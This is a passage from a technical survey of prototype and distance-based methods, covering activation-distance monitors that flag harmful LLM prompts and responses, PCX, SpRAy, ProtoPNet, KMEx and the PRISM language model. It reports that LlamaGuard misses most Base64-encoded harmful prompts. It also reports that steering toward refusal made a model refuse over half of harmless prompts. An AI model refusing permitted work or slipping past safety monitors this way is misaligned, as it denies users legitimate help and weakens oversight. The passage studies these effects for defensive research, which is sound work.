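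A hundred prompts are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates. The remedy, as with small Gaussian mixtures, is to add some variance in every direction. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' ridge-type estimator in effect does this.

Unsuitable training data lowered scores more. Fitting MLPM for Mistral on ToxicChat instead of WildGuardMix reduced the average from 87.55 to about 76. The score on WildJailbreak fell from 93.65 to 73.98, well below what flagging everything would achieve. The prototypes also depend on the model's own training. Averages were about 10 points lower with versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo2 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

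### Deciding when to steer

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used the score to decide when to steer a model towards refusing, because steering on every prompt can make it refuse harmless requests. With Llama 8B, steering on every prompt with a method by Turner and colleagues raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 2.5% to 53.8%. Steering only on prompts that MLPM flagged reduced that share to 4.7%.

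When MLPM decided whether to steer Llama, 44.6% of harmful prompts got a harmful answer, compared with 35.9% when the model was always steered, an increase the paper calls marginal. The share was 36.2% without any steering, so conditional steering was worse for Llama than no steering on both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts. Conditional steering worked better with Mistral, where harmful answers fell from 78.3% without steering to 45.9%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.9% to 3.6%.

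The simplest use of the score, answering every flagged prompt with a fixed refusal, gave the best results. Harmful answers fell to between 14.6% and 18.3% in the four models, and the system refused about 6% of harmless prompts.

### Clustering safe examples only

A prototype of harmful inputs can represent only the kinds of harm that someone has already collected examples of. Guard models have the same weakness. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaptiveGuard* that LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into seemingly random letters and digits.

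*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by modelling only safe examples. Unlike MLPM, the method examines the model's response, using the activation at its last token. A network called a sparse autoencoder converts this activation into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active. K-means then groups about 165,000 safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters.

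Chen and colleagues' simpler method, FreqMask-KM, scores a new response by finding the nearest centroid and adding up the absolute differences from it over the features most often active in safe examples. A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features matter in each cluster and measures how badly those features reconstruct the activation. They compared both methods with a Mahalanobis distance to a single mean for all the safe examples, and with a Gaussian mixture.

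The table shows the probability that a random unsafe response gets a higher score than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Only the linear probe was trained on unsafe examples.

| Method | Ministral 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
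| Mahalanobis, one mean | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 | 0.906 | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Linear probe | 0.993 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

FreqMask-KM beat the Mahalanobis distance on four of these five models, but on Qwen3 the difference was 0.001. It averaged 0.904 against 0.893, but without GPT-oss both methods average about 0.905. The Gaussian mixture, which needs no sparse autoencoder, averages 0.903. These results therefore give modest support for using many safe prototypes instead of one, and no stronger support for using sparse features.

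These results are consistent with MLPM's success, because MLPM compares the distances to a safe mean and a harmful mean, whereas Chen and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline has no harmful mean. Using examples of harm helps a great deal when they are representative. At a threshold that flags 5% of safe responses, the linear probe caught at least 90% of the unsafe ones on all five models, while the Mahalanobis distance caught 41% to 64% and FreqMask-KM caught 26% to 68%.

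### Rare, wrong and harmful inputs

An input far from the prototypes is unlike the examples behind them, but it may still be harmless. Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on two harmless sources that were missing from its safe examples: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. The threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses flagged between 12% and 92% of those from the two new sources, depending on the model.

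They then adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which reduced the false alarm rate to 4.1% or less. But the adjustment used examples from the same two sources as the test, so data from a third source could raise the rate again.

AdaptiveGuard uses distance only to detect novelty. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new prompt to the nearer of the two class means. Plainly worded harmful prompts count as familiar, and the classifier handles them. Distant prompts trigger retraining. The detector achieved an F1 score of 96.1% at detecting prompts disguised in ten different ways, although Yang and colleagues had trained the model on other disguised prompts. Every unfamiliar prompt in the test was harmful. In practice, some would be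 harmless, and a system that learned to block every unfamiliar prompt would become steadily more restrictive unless somebody checked the labels.

An unusual input can still be labelled correctly, as with the cats in cartons that Dreyer and colleagues found, which were outliers in their class but were correctly labelled "carton". Distance tracks errors better when the reference examples are correct answers to nearly the same question. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) took templates for mathematics, finance and engineering problems and varied the names and numbers. For each template, they averaged a model's activations over each of 200 correct answers and measured how far a new answer was from these averages. With Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong answer had a larger Mahalanobis distance than a right one in 74% to 80% of pairs.

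Much of that signal was in the text itself. Counting the words and symbols that differ between an answer and the most similar correct one gave 70% to 78%. A correct answer that takes an unusual route would score as suspicious on both measures.

The opposite mistake, missing a harmful input because it looks familiar, is harder to fix by moving the threshold. In every model Chen and colleagues studied, unsafe responses in some clusters were closer to the centroid than safe ones. MLPM compares inputs with a harmful prototype but still misses subtle cases. With all four models, it misclassified 24% of the WildGuardMix prompts about social stereotypes and unfair discrimination and 17% of those about fraud and illegal activities, but none of those about violence or cyberattacks. People would also disagree about some of the prompts it missed, such as a role-play that asks for arguments in favour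 of limiting free speech.

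## Explaining a prediction by comparing it with typical ones

A monitor that measures distance can flag an input as unusual, but the distance alone doesn't show which features make it unusual. Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), the method for which Dreyer and colleagues fitted their Gaussian mixtures, compares a prediction with typical predictions of the same class and lists the differences. This requires measuring how much each feature contributed to the prediction, because a network can detect a feature without using it to make the prediction.

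### Activation and relevance

A unit's activation is how strongly it responds to an input. Its relevance is an estimate of how much that response contributed to a chosen output, such as the logit for "flamingo". Suppose the final hidden layer has four units, which respond to feathers, red colour, water and sky. For one photograph their activations are 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the output layer multiplies them by 2, 2, 1 and 0 and adds the results to get a logit of 15. The units' contributions are 4, 6, 5 and 0, so the sky unit has no relevance even though its activation is the largest.

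Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) extends this calculation to many layers. It starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each unit j among the units i of the layer before it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_m z_mj) R_j.

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i times the weight that connects it to unit j. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays roughly the same from layer to layer. Dreyer and colleagues mostly use a version called the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

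Relevance divides a prediction among units, but it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if a given unit were removed. If feathers and red colour are each enough for a confident "flamingo" prediction, both can have high relevance even though removing either one would change little.

### How PCX works

PCX doesn't change the network. In a convolutional layer, Dreyer and colleagues treat each feature map as one concept and proceed as follows:

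1. For every training image of a class, compute the relevance of each feature map to the class logit and add it up over all positions. Then divide by the sum of the absolute values, which turns the scores into percentages.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these relevance vectors to obtain the prototypes.
3. Show the training image nearest to each prototype. To show what a concept stands for, display the parts of images for which it was most relevant.
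4. For a new image, compute the relevance vector ν and its log-likelihood under the mixture for the predicted class. If this is low compared with the training images, the prediction is unusual.
5. Find the component that gives ν the highest density and subtract its mean μ. Positive entries in ν − μ are concepts that the prediction over-uses, and negative entries are concepts that it under-uses.

In Dreyer and colleagues' main example, a network classifies a photograph as "flamingo" with a likelihood slightly below the usual range. The closest prototype represents flamingos standing in water. For this photograph, the network relies on feathers about as much as in the prototype, but more on water and less on red. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the picture contains an unusual amount of water and that the bird is less red than expected.

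The conclusion about redness is less secure because the scores are percentages, so a rise in one lowers the others. Suppose feathers, red and water typically have relevance scores of 4, 6 and 2, or 33%, 50% and 17% of the total. In the invented photograph above, they have scores of 4, 6 and 5, or 27%, 40% and 33%. Red seems under-used by 10 percentage points, although its score is 6 in both cases. An analyst should therefore also check the unscaled relevance scores.

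The list of differences also treats each concept separately, whereas the likelihood depends on how the concepts combine. Suppose two concepts each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.1 if both are 1 above the mean, but 10 if one is 1 above and the other 1 below. The individual differences are equally large in both cases, but the second combination is much rarer. Dreyer and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the distance into terms for single concepts and terms for pairs.

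### What PCX found in ImageNet

The prototypes revealed wrong labels besides those of the tigers and buses already mentioned. The class "lacewing" contained Leopard Lacewings, which are butterflies rather than lacewings, and "lynx" contained Blue Lynx Ragdolls, a breed of domestic cat.

Other prototypes came from poor images. Many training pictures had low resolution, and some of the networks' feature maps responded to blur and supported classes such as "milk can" and "Windsor tie". This explained one failure to detect an unfamiliar input. VGG-16 classified a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie, and PCX matched it to a prototype because blur was highly relevant to both. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, one prototype consisted of pictures of men in uniform with their heads cut off by automatic cropping. The network had learned to use the uniform as evidence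 for the helmet.

PCX also found shortcuts that affected only part of a class. These included cats in buckets, dogs with tennis balls, white wolves behind fences, and the cats in cartons mentioned earlier, which received a high probability for "carton".

An analyst can find such problems by looking at about eight prototypes per class instead of 1,300 training images. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes still means inspecting about 8,000 prototypes.

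### Relevance compared with activation

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance scores make better prototypes than activations, using 20 ImageNet classes. They averaged the results over many layers of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and used five measures:

- Faithfulness: how far the class logit falls when the researchers switch off concepts, starting with the most important ones in the nearest prototype.
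- Stability: how similar the prototypes are when they come from different subsets of the data.
- Sparseness: how strongly a prototype concentrates on a few concepts.
- Coverage: the percentage of new images that the prototypes assign to the correct class out of eight related animal classes. Chance is 12.5%.
- Outlier detection: how well the likelihood separates images of those eight classes from images of five others in the same family. Chance is 50.

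Each cell gives the scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order. Higher is better.

| Measure | Relevance (LRP, ε-rule) | Largest activation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 |
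| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |

Besides its advantage in coverage, relevance has a large advantage in outlier detection. Its advantage in faithfulness, the only measure that tests what the network uses, is only 3% to 17% over the better of the two activation scores. That advantage also depends on how relevance is computed, since one method, guided backpropagation, scored slightly below the better activation score on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

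The table has no result for switching off concepts in a random order, so it doesn't show how good either ranking is. Heydari, Said and colleagues included this baseline in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026), which applies PCX to networks that find floods and cars in drone images. They ranked the concepts separately for each image. Rankings by activation were only slightly better than random, and rankings by LRP were clearly better.

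The gain in coverage may come partly from the class information in relevance vectors. A relevance vector explains one chosen class, so unlike activations, it depends on the weights that lead to that class. If the chosen class is the network's own prediction, the vector already reflects that prediction, which makes it easier to sort by class.

PCX also did well at detecting images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on bird species, it scored 98.0 on average, compared with 92.0 for a method that uses only the highest softmax probability. Energy, a method that uses all the logits, did slightly better than PCX for networks trained on ImageNet (99.6 against 99.1) and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (89.5 against 87.2). PCX used only one prototype per class in these tests, so they don't show whether using several would work better.

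### SpRAy and prediction strategies

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) had already clustered explanations to find the different ways a model recognises a class, which they call prediction strategies. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but worked out the answers from the questioner's reactions (Samek and Müller, 2019, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*).

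Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), continues LRP back to the pixels to produce a heatmap of each image. It shrinks the heatmaps of a class to a common size and links each one to the most similar others. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of these links to place closely linked heatmaps near each other. The position of a large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many distinct groups there are.

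Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an image classifier that was not a neural network and found four strategies for recognising horses. The classifier relied on a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a source tag in upright pictures, or a source tag in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the evidence for "horse" became much weaker. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters because they show that the tag changes the answer.

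SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when they checked heatmaps by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, because this padding was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

A pixel heatmap records where the evidence is, which probably explains why the source tag produced two clusters. PCX adds up relevance over all positions, so it could merge the two clusters, but it also cannot distinguish pictures that have the same concepts in different arrangements. PCX directly scores how typical a new prediction is, which the original SpRAy did not do. An analyst can combine the two approaches by giving SpRAy relevance scores from an intermediate layer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,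 Clever Hans*, point out that this can separate concepts that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour.

Rare strategies remain hard to find. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each of the smallest groups had only 8 of the 800 training images. They concluded that SpRAy works poorly with such imbalance and with complex features, such as a person's gender in a portrait. The network may still have a shortcut even if SpRAy finds no suspicious cluster.

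A cluster is also not necessarily a separate way of reaching a decision. Heydari and colleagues divided a network's car detections into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars, and described these four groups as four strategies. But they chose the number of groups themselves, and they took the relevance scores from the network's first block of layers, where colour is likely to dominate. A later layer might have grouped the same detections by viewing angle or type of vehicle.

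### How decisions form during training

PCX and SpRAy describe a network after training, while I2X, the method in Li and colleagues' work on digit classifiers, tracks a network's evidence during training. I2X's prototypes are recurring image patches, such as strokes, and can belong to several classes.

I2X clusters the patches using the finished network, then examines copies of the network saved earlier in training. For each copy, GradCAM uses gradients to produce a heatmap of the evidence for the predicted class. The intensity of a prototype in an image is the average heatmap value over the image's patches that belong to that prototype.

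Li and colleagues then compare successive copies. They group images whose class probabilities changed in similar ways and average the changes within each group. If the rows of Π contain the groups' average increases in prototype intensity, and the rows of C contain their average changes in class probability, they compute

β = (ΠᵀΠ + λI)⁻¹ΠᵀC.

This is a ridge regression, in which λ keeps the coefficients small. Each entry of β estimates how much the probability of a class rises or falls when a prototype becomes more intense.

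In one network, the digit 7 separated first from 2 and 6. A 6 lacks the horizontal stroke at the top of a 7 and the diagonal below it. The 7 took longer to separate from 1 and 9 because they share several strokes with it. When Li and colleagues retrained the network with the data in a different order, it first separated 7 from 2 by a dot at the upper centre instead of a corner at the right. It also mistook more 7s for 2s. Part of this difference could come from the clustering, since the prototypes depend on the trained network.

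In the second network, one prototype switched between supporting 7 and supporting 2. Li and colleagues continued training on a tenth of the data, with or without the images that contained this prototype. After one pass, confusions between 2 and 7 on the test set averaged 14.8 with all the images and 9.8 without those images. On CIFAR-10, confusions between cats and dogs fell from 261 to 239 with a similar procedure, but the standard deviations over five runs were 31 and 22, so the difference could be due to chance. A better control would remove the same number of images at random.

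Li and colleagues say that I2X assigns responsibility rather than identifying causes, which is fair because the regression shows which changes happened together. To show that the network uses the corner of a 7, they would have to alter the corner and see whether the network's answer changes.

### A shortcut that becomes the prototype

The watermark in the class "carton" is a hard case for PCX because it was the most characteristic concept of the class prototype. A picture of a carton with the watermark therefore looks typical, while a good picture without it may look unusual, so an automatic check based on typicality would favour pictures with the watermark. The model's use of the watermark as a shortcut is visible only in the list of concepts, and a person has to recognise that a watermark is poor evidence for a carton.

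The earlier example of red zeros and green ones is an extreme case of this. Only colour affects the logit for "zero", so colour has 100% of the relevance for every zero. PCX would therefore expose this shortcut, which L_C did not detect.

However, you couldn't detect the mistake from the likelihood if the network then received a green zero. Suppose the logit for "one" is the negative of the logit for "zero". The network answers "one", and colour again has 100% of the relevance, as it does for every real one, so the wrong prediction is completely typical.

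SpRAy could separate the source tags from other evidence because most horse pictures had no tag. If every horse picture had had one, there would have been no untagged pictures to compare them with.

### A correct prediction for an unusual reason

PCX can also raise a false alarm by flagging a correct prediction that has a sound basis. Dreyer and colleagues describe a picture of a bald eagle hanging as an exhibit in a room. ResNet-18 classified it correctly using the feathers, which are reasonable evidence for an eagle and were also relevant in the closest prototype. The likelihood was still low because the yellow beak and the usual surroundings were missing from the evidence.

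Two other correct predictions had equally low likelihoods for worse reasons. VGG-16 recognised an ostrich partly by the fence in front of it, and an ambulance partly by the blur in a low-resolution picture. Rejecting all unlikely predictions would mean rejecting the eagle along with these two.

For an image of a sleeping cat in the class "tiger cat", the nearest prototype was a tiger, because so many training images had the wrong label. The prediction used cat features more than this prototype did, as a sound prediction for this class should. It also used jaguar features more, probably because of the pattern on the cat's blanket.

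PCX's warnings are sometimes right. For example, when Heydari and colleagues' network mistook a window in a roof for a white car, PCX flagged the detection because it relied more than usual on a concept for the side windows of white vehicles. But a close-up of a real car's side window might produce the same difference, so someone has to look at the picture to tell the two cases apart.

### What people still have to judge

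People have to name the concepts, and the example images don't always make clear what a concept is. One feature map that was relevant for cartons responded to spider webs and other thin lines. Dreyer and colleagues thought it was reacting either to writing on the boxes or to the watermark. Writing is common on real cartons, so relying on it would be more reasonable than relying on a watermark. Removing the watermark and running the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, would show how much the watermark affected the prediction.

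Whether a concept is legitimate evidence depends on where people will use the model. Water may be acceptable evidence for a flamingo in a collection of wildlife photographs, but it would be misleading in a zoo where other birds stand in the same pond. PCX can measure how much a network relies on water in either place, but it can't show whether that reliance is acceptable because it doesn't take the task into account.

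Automatic scores can't replace these decisions. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) proposes measures for prototype-based explanations, one of which compares the prototypes with known true ones in the data. It warns that a poorly fitted model can score badly on this measure even if the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning.

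## Classifiers that decide by prototypes

Some classifiers compute their predictions from prototypes, so moving a prototype can change the prediction. PCX uses prototypes only to describe a network that is already trained, and deleting them would leave every prediction unchanged.

### What faithfulness means in each case

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model arrived at its output. Researchers have to test whether PCX explanations are faithful, as Dreyer and colleagues did by switching off concepts. If a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest prototype, the list of distances to the prototypes is faithful by construction, because those distances determine the class.

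That guarantee covers only the last step. People see pictures of the prototypes rather than the distances, so they may infer the wrong reason for a small distance. If researchers made the classifier by converting an ordinary network, they also have to check whether its decisions still match the original's, because an explanation that is faithful to the converted model may be wrong about the original.

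### ProtoPNet

The best-known classifier of this kind is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built to recognise 200 species of birds. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region of the picture. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. To classify a picture, the network takes three steps:

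1. It computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and every vector in the grid.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
3. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to get a logit for each species.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

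During training, the loss pulls at least one region of each picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other species. Chen, Li and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest vector from a training picture of the same species, so that people can look at the patch it corresponds to. Finally, they refit the weights in the last layer. When a region is close to a prototype, they infer that the picture contains a concept similar to the one the prototype represents. Critics have mainly attacked this inference.

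### KMEx: converting a trained network

ProtoPNet needs its own architecture and training procedure. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, avoid both with KMEx, short for K-Means Explainer:

1. Take a trained classifier and keep its encoder, which consists of all the layers before the last one, with unchanged weights.
2. Run k-means separately on the encoder's activations for each class.
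3. Discard the last linear layer and give each new input the class of the nearest centroid.

To show a prototype, they display the training image nearest to the centroid. With one centroid per class, the method would be nearest-mean classification.

ResNet34, an image classifier whose final hidden layer produces 512 numbers, was converted to a KMEx model on seven datasets. The KMEx models used 20 centroids per class on CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women, and 5 on the others. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, it was 85.3% for KMEx and 85.6% for the original. Two models with these accuracies could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of the images, so similar accuracy doesn't establish that KMEx makes the same decisions as the original.

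Neural collapse helps explain why the conversion reduces accuracy so little, since it brings the members of a class close to their own centroids. It also makes the five centroids of a class more alike, so a viewer learns less from seeing all of them.

Gautam and colleagues also measured the quality of the explanations. Each cell gives the results first for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then for CelebA.

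| Measure | Original ResNet34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 99.4% / 98.5% | 99.4% / 98.3% | 99.4% / 98.1% |
| Ghosted prototypes (lower is better) | n/a | 0% / 0% | 61% / 70% |
| Difference between its heatmaps and the original's (lower is better) | 0 | 0.13 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 4.79 |
| Robustness of heatmaps (higher is better) | 0.40 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.70 |
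| Overlap between prototypes (lower is better) | n/a | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.72 |

A ghosted prototype is one that is not the nearest prototype to any training image. In ProtoPNet, such a prototype can still affect a logit, because the last layer adds up the scores of all the prototypes. The claim by Gautam and colleagues that ghosted prototypes are never used for prediction is therefore too strong for ProtoPNet. KMEx's ghosting score of zero is almost automatic, because k-means rarely leaves a cluster empty.

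The heatmaps come from LRP, and those for KMEx resemble those for the original model because both models use the same encoder. To measure robustness, Gautam and colleagues replaced the least relevant pixels with noise and recorded how much the predicted probability fell. KMEx did about as well as the original, or slightly worse, so the conversion doesn't make the heatmaps more robust.

The overlap scores are the hardest to compare between models because they depend on the scale of the activations. For each prototype, the score measures how evenly the softmax of its similarities to all the prototypes is spread, from 0 to 1. Suppose ten prototypes are all at distance 1 from each other, and similarity is minus the distance. The overlap is then 0.97. If all the activations become ten times as large, it falls to 0.002, although the nearest prototype to every input stays the same.

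Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx produces a new model rather than an explanation of the old one. They also say that people still have to compare the prototypes with the input.

### The prototypes already inside a standard network

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that a standard convolutional classifier already has the form of a prototype classifier. Its last convolutional block produces a vector h_r for each of R positions in the picture. The network averages them and takes the dot product with the output layer's weights c_j for class j. Averaging first or last gives the same result:

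((1/R) Σ_r h_r) · c_j = (1/R) Σ_r (h_r · c_j).

The logit is therefore the average similarity between the positions and c_j, which acts as the only prototype of its class.

Boubekki and Clemmensen then show that c_j represents its class poorly. In ResNet34, the average cosine between c_j and the activations of its own class was 0.46 to 0.51 on three datasets, while a single k-means centroid scored 0.79 to 0.93. The low cosines come partly from the choice of origin. Suppose two classes have means (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the weights for the first class are (1, −1). These weights point exactly from the midpoint of the two means towards the first, yet their cosine with (3, 1) is only 0.45. A low cosine therefore doesn't show that a classifier is bad, but it does support their conclusion that the weights don't represent typical members of the class.

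Replacing the weights with centroids, as KMEx does, explains the last step but not the encoder. To look further back, Boubekki and Clemmensen leave the network frozen and apply k-means to its vectors at single positions. ResNet34 has four blocks of layers, and they compare two versions:

- B4 uses only the output of the fourth block. It assigns every position in the picture to the nearest prototype, and the class with the most positions wins.
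- B234 combines the second, third and fourth blocks. It enlarges their outputs to the same resolution, rescales them, joins the three vectors at each position into one, and then proceeds like B4.

Both versions produce a map that divides the picture into regions by prototype, such as parts of a bird and the background. A separate calculation uses the weights of the original output layer to estimate how much each region supports a class. This estimate describes the original classifier, while the regions and their votes come from the new one.

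The table shows accuracy on test images. STL10 contains photographs of ten kinds of objects, and CUB-200 contains the 200 bird species.

| Model | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet34 | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| B4 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| B234 | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

Boubekki and Clemmensen say that B234 trades a slight loss of accuracy for more detailed and meaningful maps. The loss is slight only on MNIST, and on the birds it is 26 points. The improvement in the maps, which they illustrate with a red-bellied woodpecker, is harder to quantify.

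Some of the loss may come from the rescaling. The printed formula gives each block's vector a length of one divided by its number of channels. In a standard ResNet34, the second block has 128 channels and the fourth has 512, so a given angle between two vectors adds 16 times as much to the squared distance in the second block as in the fourth. The fourth block's features, which separate the species best, therefore count least. Giving the blocks equal weight would show how much of the loss comes from the rescaling and how much from using earlier layers.

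### Training a network to use several layers

*MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) also takes prototypes from four depths of a network, but it trains the network for this purpose. It divides the channels at each depth into groups, usually of 32, and finds the main direction of each group's vectors across the whole dataset. It calls these directions concept prototypes. Every class shares them, so they resemble CAVs more than class centroids. An image's response to a direction is the highest cosine similarity at any position, rescaled from 0 to 1.

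In MCPNet, a class prototype is the network's average pattern of responses to images of that class. The model assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is most similar to the image's own response pattern, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. One part of the training loss makes the network respond similarly to images of the same class and differently to images of different classes. Another part discourages different groups of channels from carrying the same information.

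With ResNet50, MCPNet was 80.2% accurate on the bird species, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary classifier. It was 1 percentage point less accurate than the ordinary classifier on a set of 50 animal species and 0.3 points less accurate on a set of everyday objects. B234 and MCPNet differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that using early layers to make decisions need not reduce accuracy if training prepares those layers for the task.

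Wang and colleagues also tested the network on kinds of animal that were not in its training data, using five pictures of each to compute the class patterns. MCPNet was 73.8% accurate, compared with 60.6% for the ordinary network with the same matching rule. The directions from early layers tended to show colours and those from late layers parts of objects, which gives a viewer more information than late layers alone. But a person still has to work out what each direction means from the images that activate it most strongly.

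### PRISM: prototypes in a language model

Ordinary language models have no small set of classes to cluster, since the next token can be any of tens of thousands. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, deal with this by placing prototypes in the space of the final hidden layer. Ley and colleagues work at Harvard University and the company Guide Labs, and their architecture is called PRISM. Let z be the final hidden activation at one position, p_1, p_2, … the learned prototypes, and W the weights of the output layer. The model proceeds as follows:

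1. Compute the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, and set negative values to zero.
2. Keep only the highest similarities, for example the top 16 or 32. These are the activations a_i, and the other prototypes get zero.
3. Reconstruct the hidden activation as ẑ = Σ_i a_i p_i.
4. Compute the residual r = z − ẑ, which is whatever the prototypes have missed.
5. Compute the logits as Wr + Σ_i a_i Wp_i.

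Suppose z is (4, 3) and the active prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their cosines with z are 0.8 and 0.6, so the reconstruction is (3.2, 2.4) and the residual is (0.8, 0.6). If the output weights for the token "help" are (2, 1), its logit is 11. The prototypes contribute 6.4 and 2.4, and the residual contributes 2.2.

In a real example, the model had to continue a children's story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly supported "bit", another "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "care". For each prototype, Ley and colleagues can retrieve training passages that activate it strongly. As in Das and colleagues' propaganda detector, extra terms in the training loss keep the prototypes and the real activations close to each other.

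The residual makes it unclear whether PRISM decides by prototypes. Steps 3 to 5 add up to Wz, which an ordinary language model also computes. In the toy example, shortening the prototype (4, 0) to (2, 0) would lower its contribution from 6.4 to 3.2 and raise the residual's from 2.2 to 5.4, so the logit would still be 11. The prototypes do shape the model during training, and an operator can change the output by removing a prototype's contribution while holding the residual fixed. But in normal use they split up a logit that the model could compute without them, whereas KMEx can't classify anything without its centroids.

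The residual is small by some measures. In a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple stories, with 1,024 prototypes of which 16 could be active, the prototypes supplied 94% of the support for the correct next token. But removing the residual still raised the loss by 0.64, from 1.25 to 1.89, which raised the perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) from 3.5 to 6.6. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08.

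Allowing more active prototypes makes the model rely less on the residual but makes the explanation harder to read. Removing the residual added 0.95 to the loss with 8 active prototypes, but only 0.20 with 64. With the same increase in prototypes, the correct token's typical rank in the active prototypes' lists of favoured tokens worsened from about 5 to 43.

For larger models, Ley and colleagues report reconstruction errors between 0.06 and 0.09. A small error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the output. In the toy example, the residual has 4% of the squared length of z but contributes 20% of the logit.

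PRISM also predicts text less well than an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data. Perplexity was higher in all five comparisons after training on 10 billion tokens:

| Training text and model size | Ordinary model | PRISM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124 million parameters | 21.45 | 23.56 | 10% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 13% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 14% |
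| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 5% |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 15% |

The 5% figure comes from a later run with different settings, so it doesn't show that the penalty shrinks as models grow. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM took 40 to 50 billion tokens to match the perplexity the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. Its average score on seven multiple-choice tests ranged from 2.4 points below the ordinary model's to 0.1 points above.

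### Does showing the prototypes explain the decision?

The case for prototype classifiers rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The model computes its answer by a simple rule from the distances between the input's activation and the prototypes.
2. Each prototype corresponds to a real example that people can look at.
3. When two activations are close, people who look at the two examples can see in what respect the model treats them as alike.

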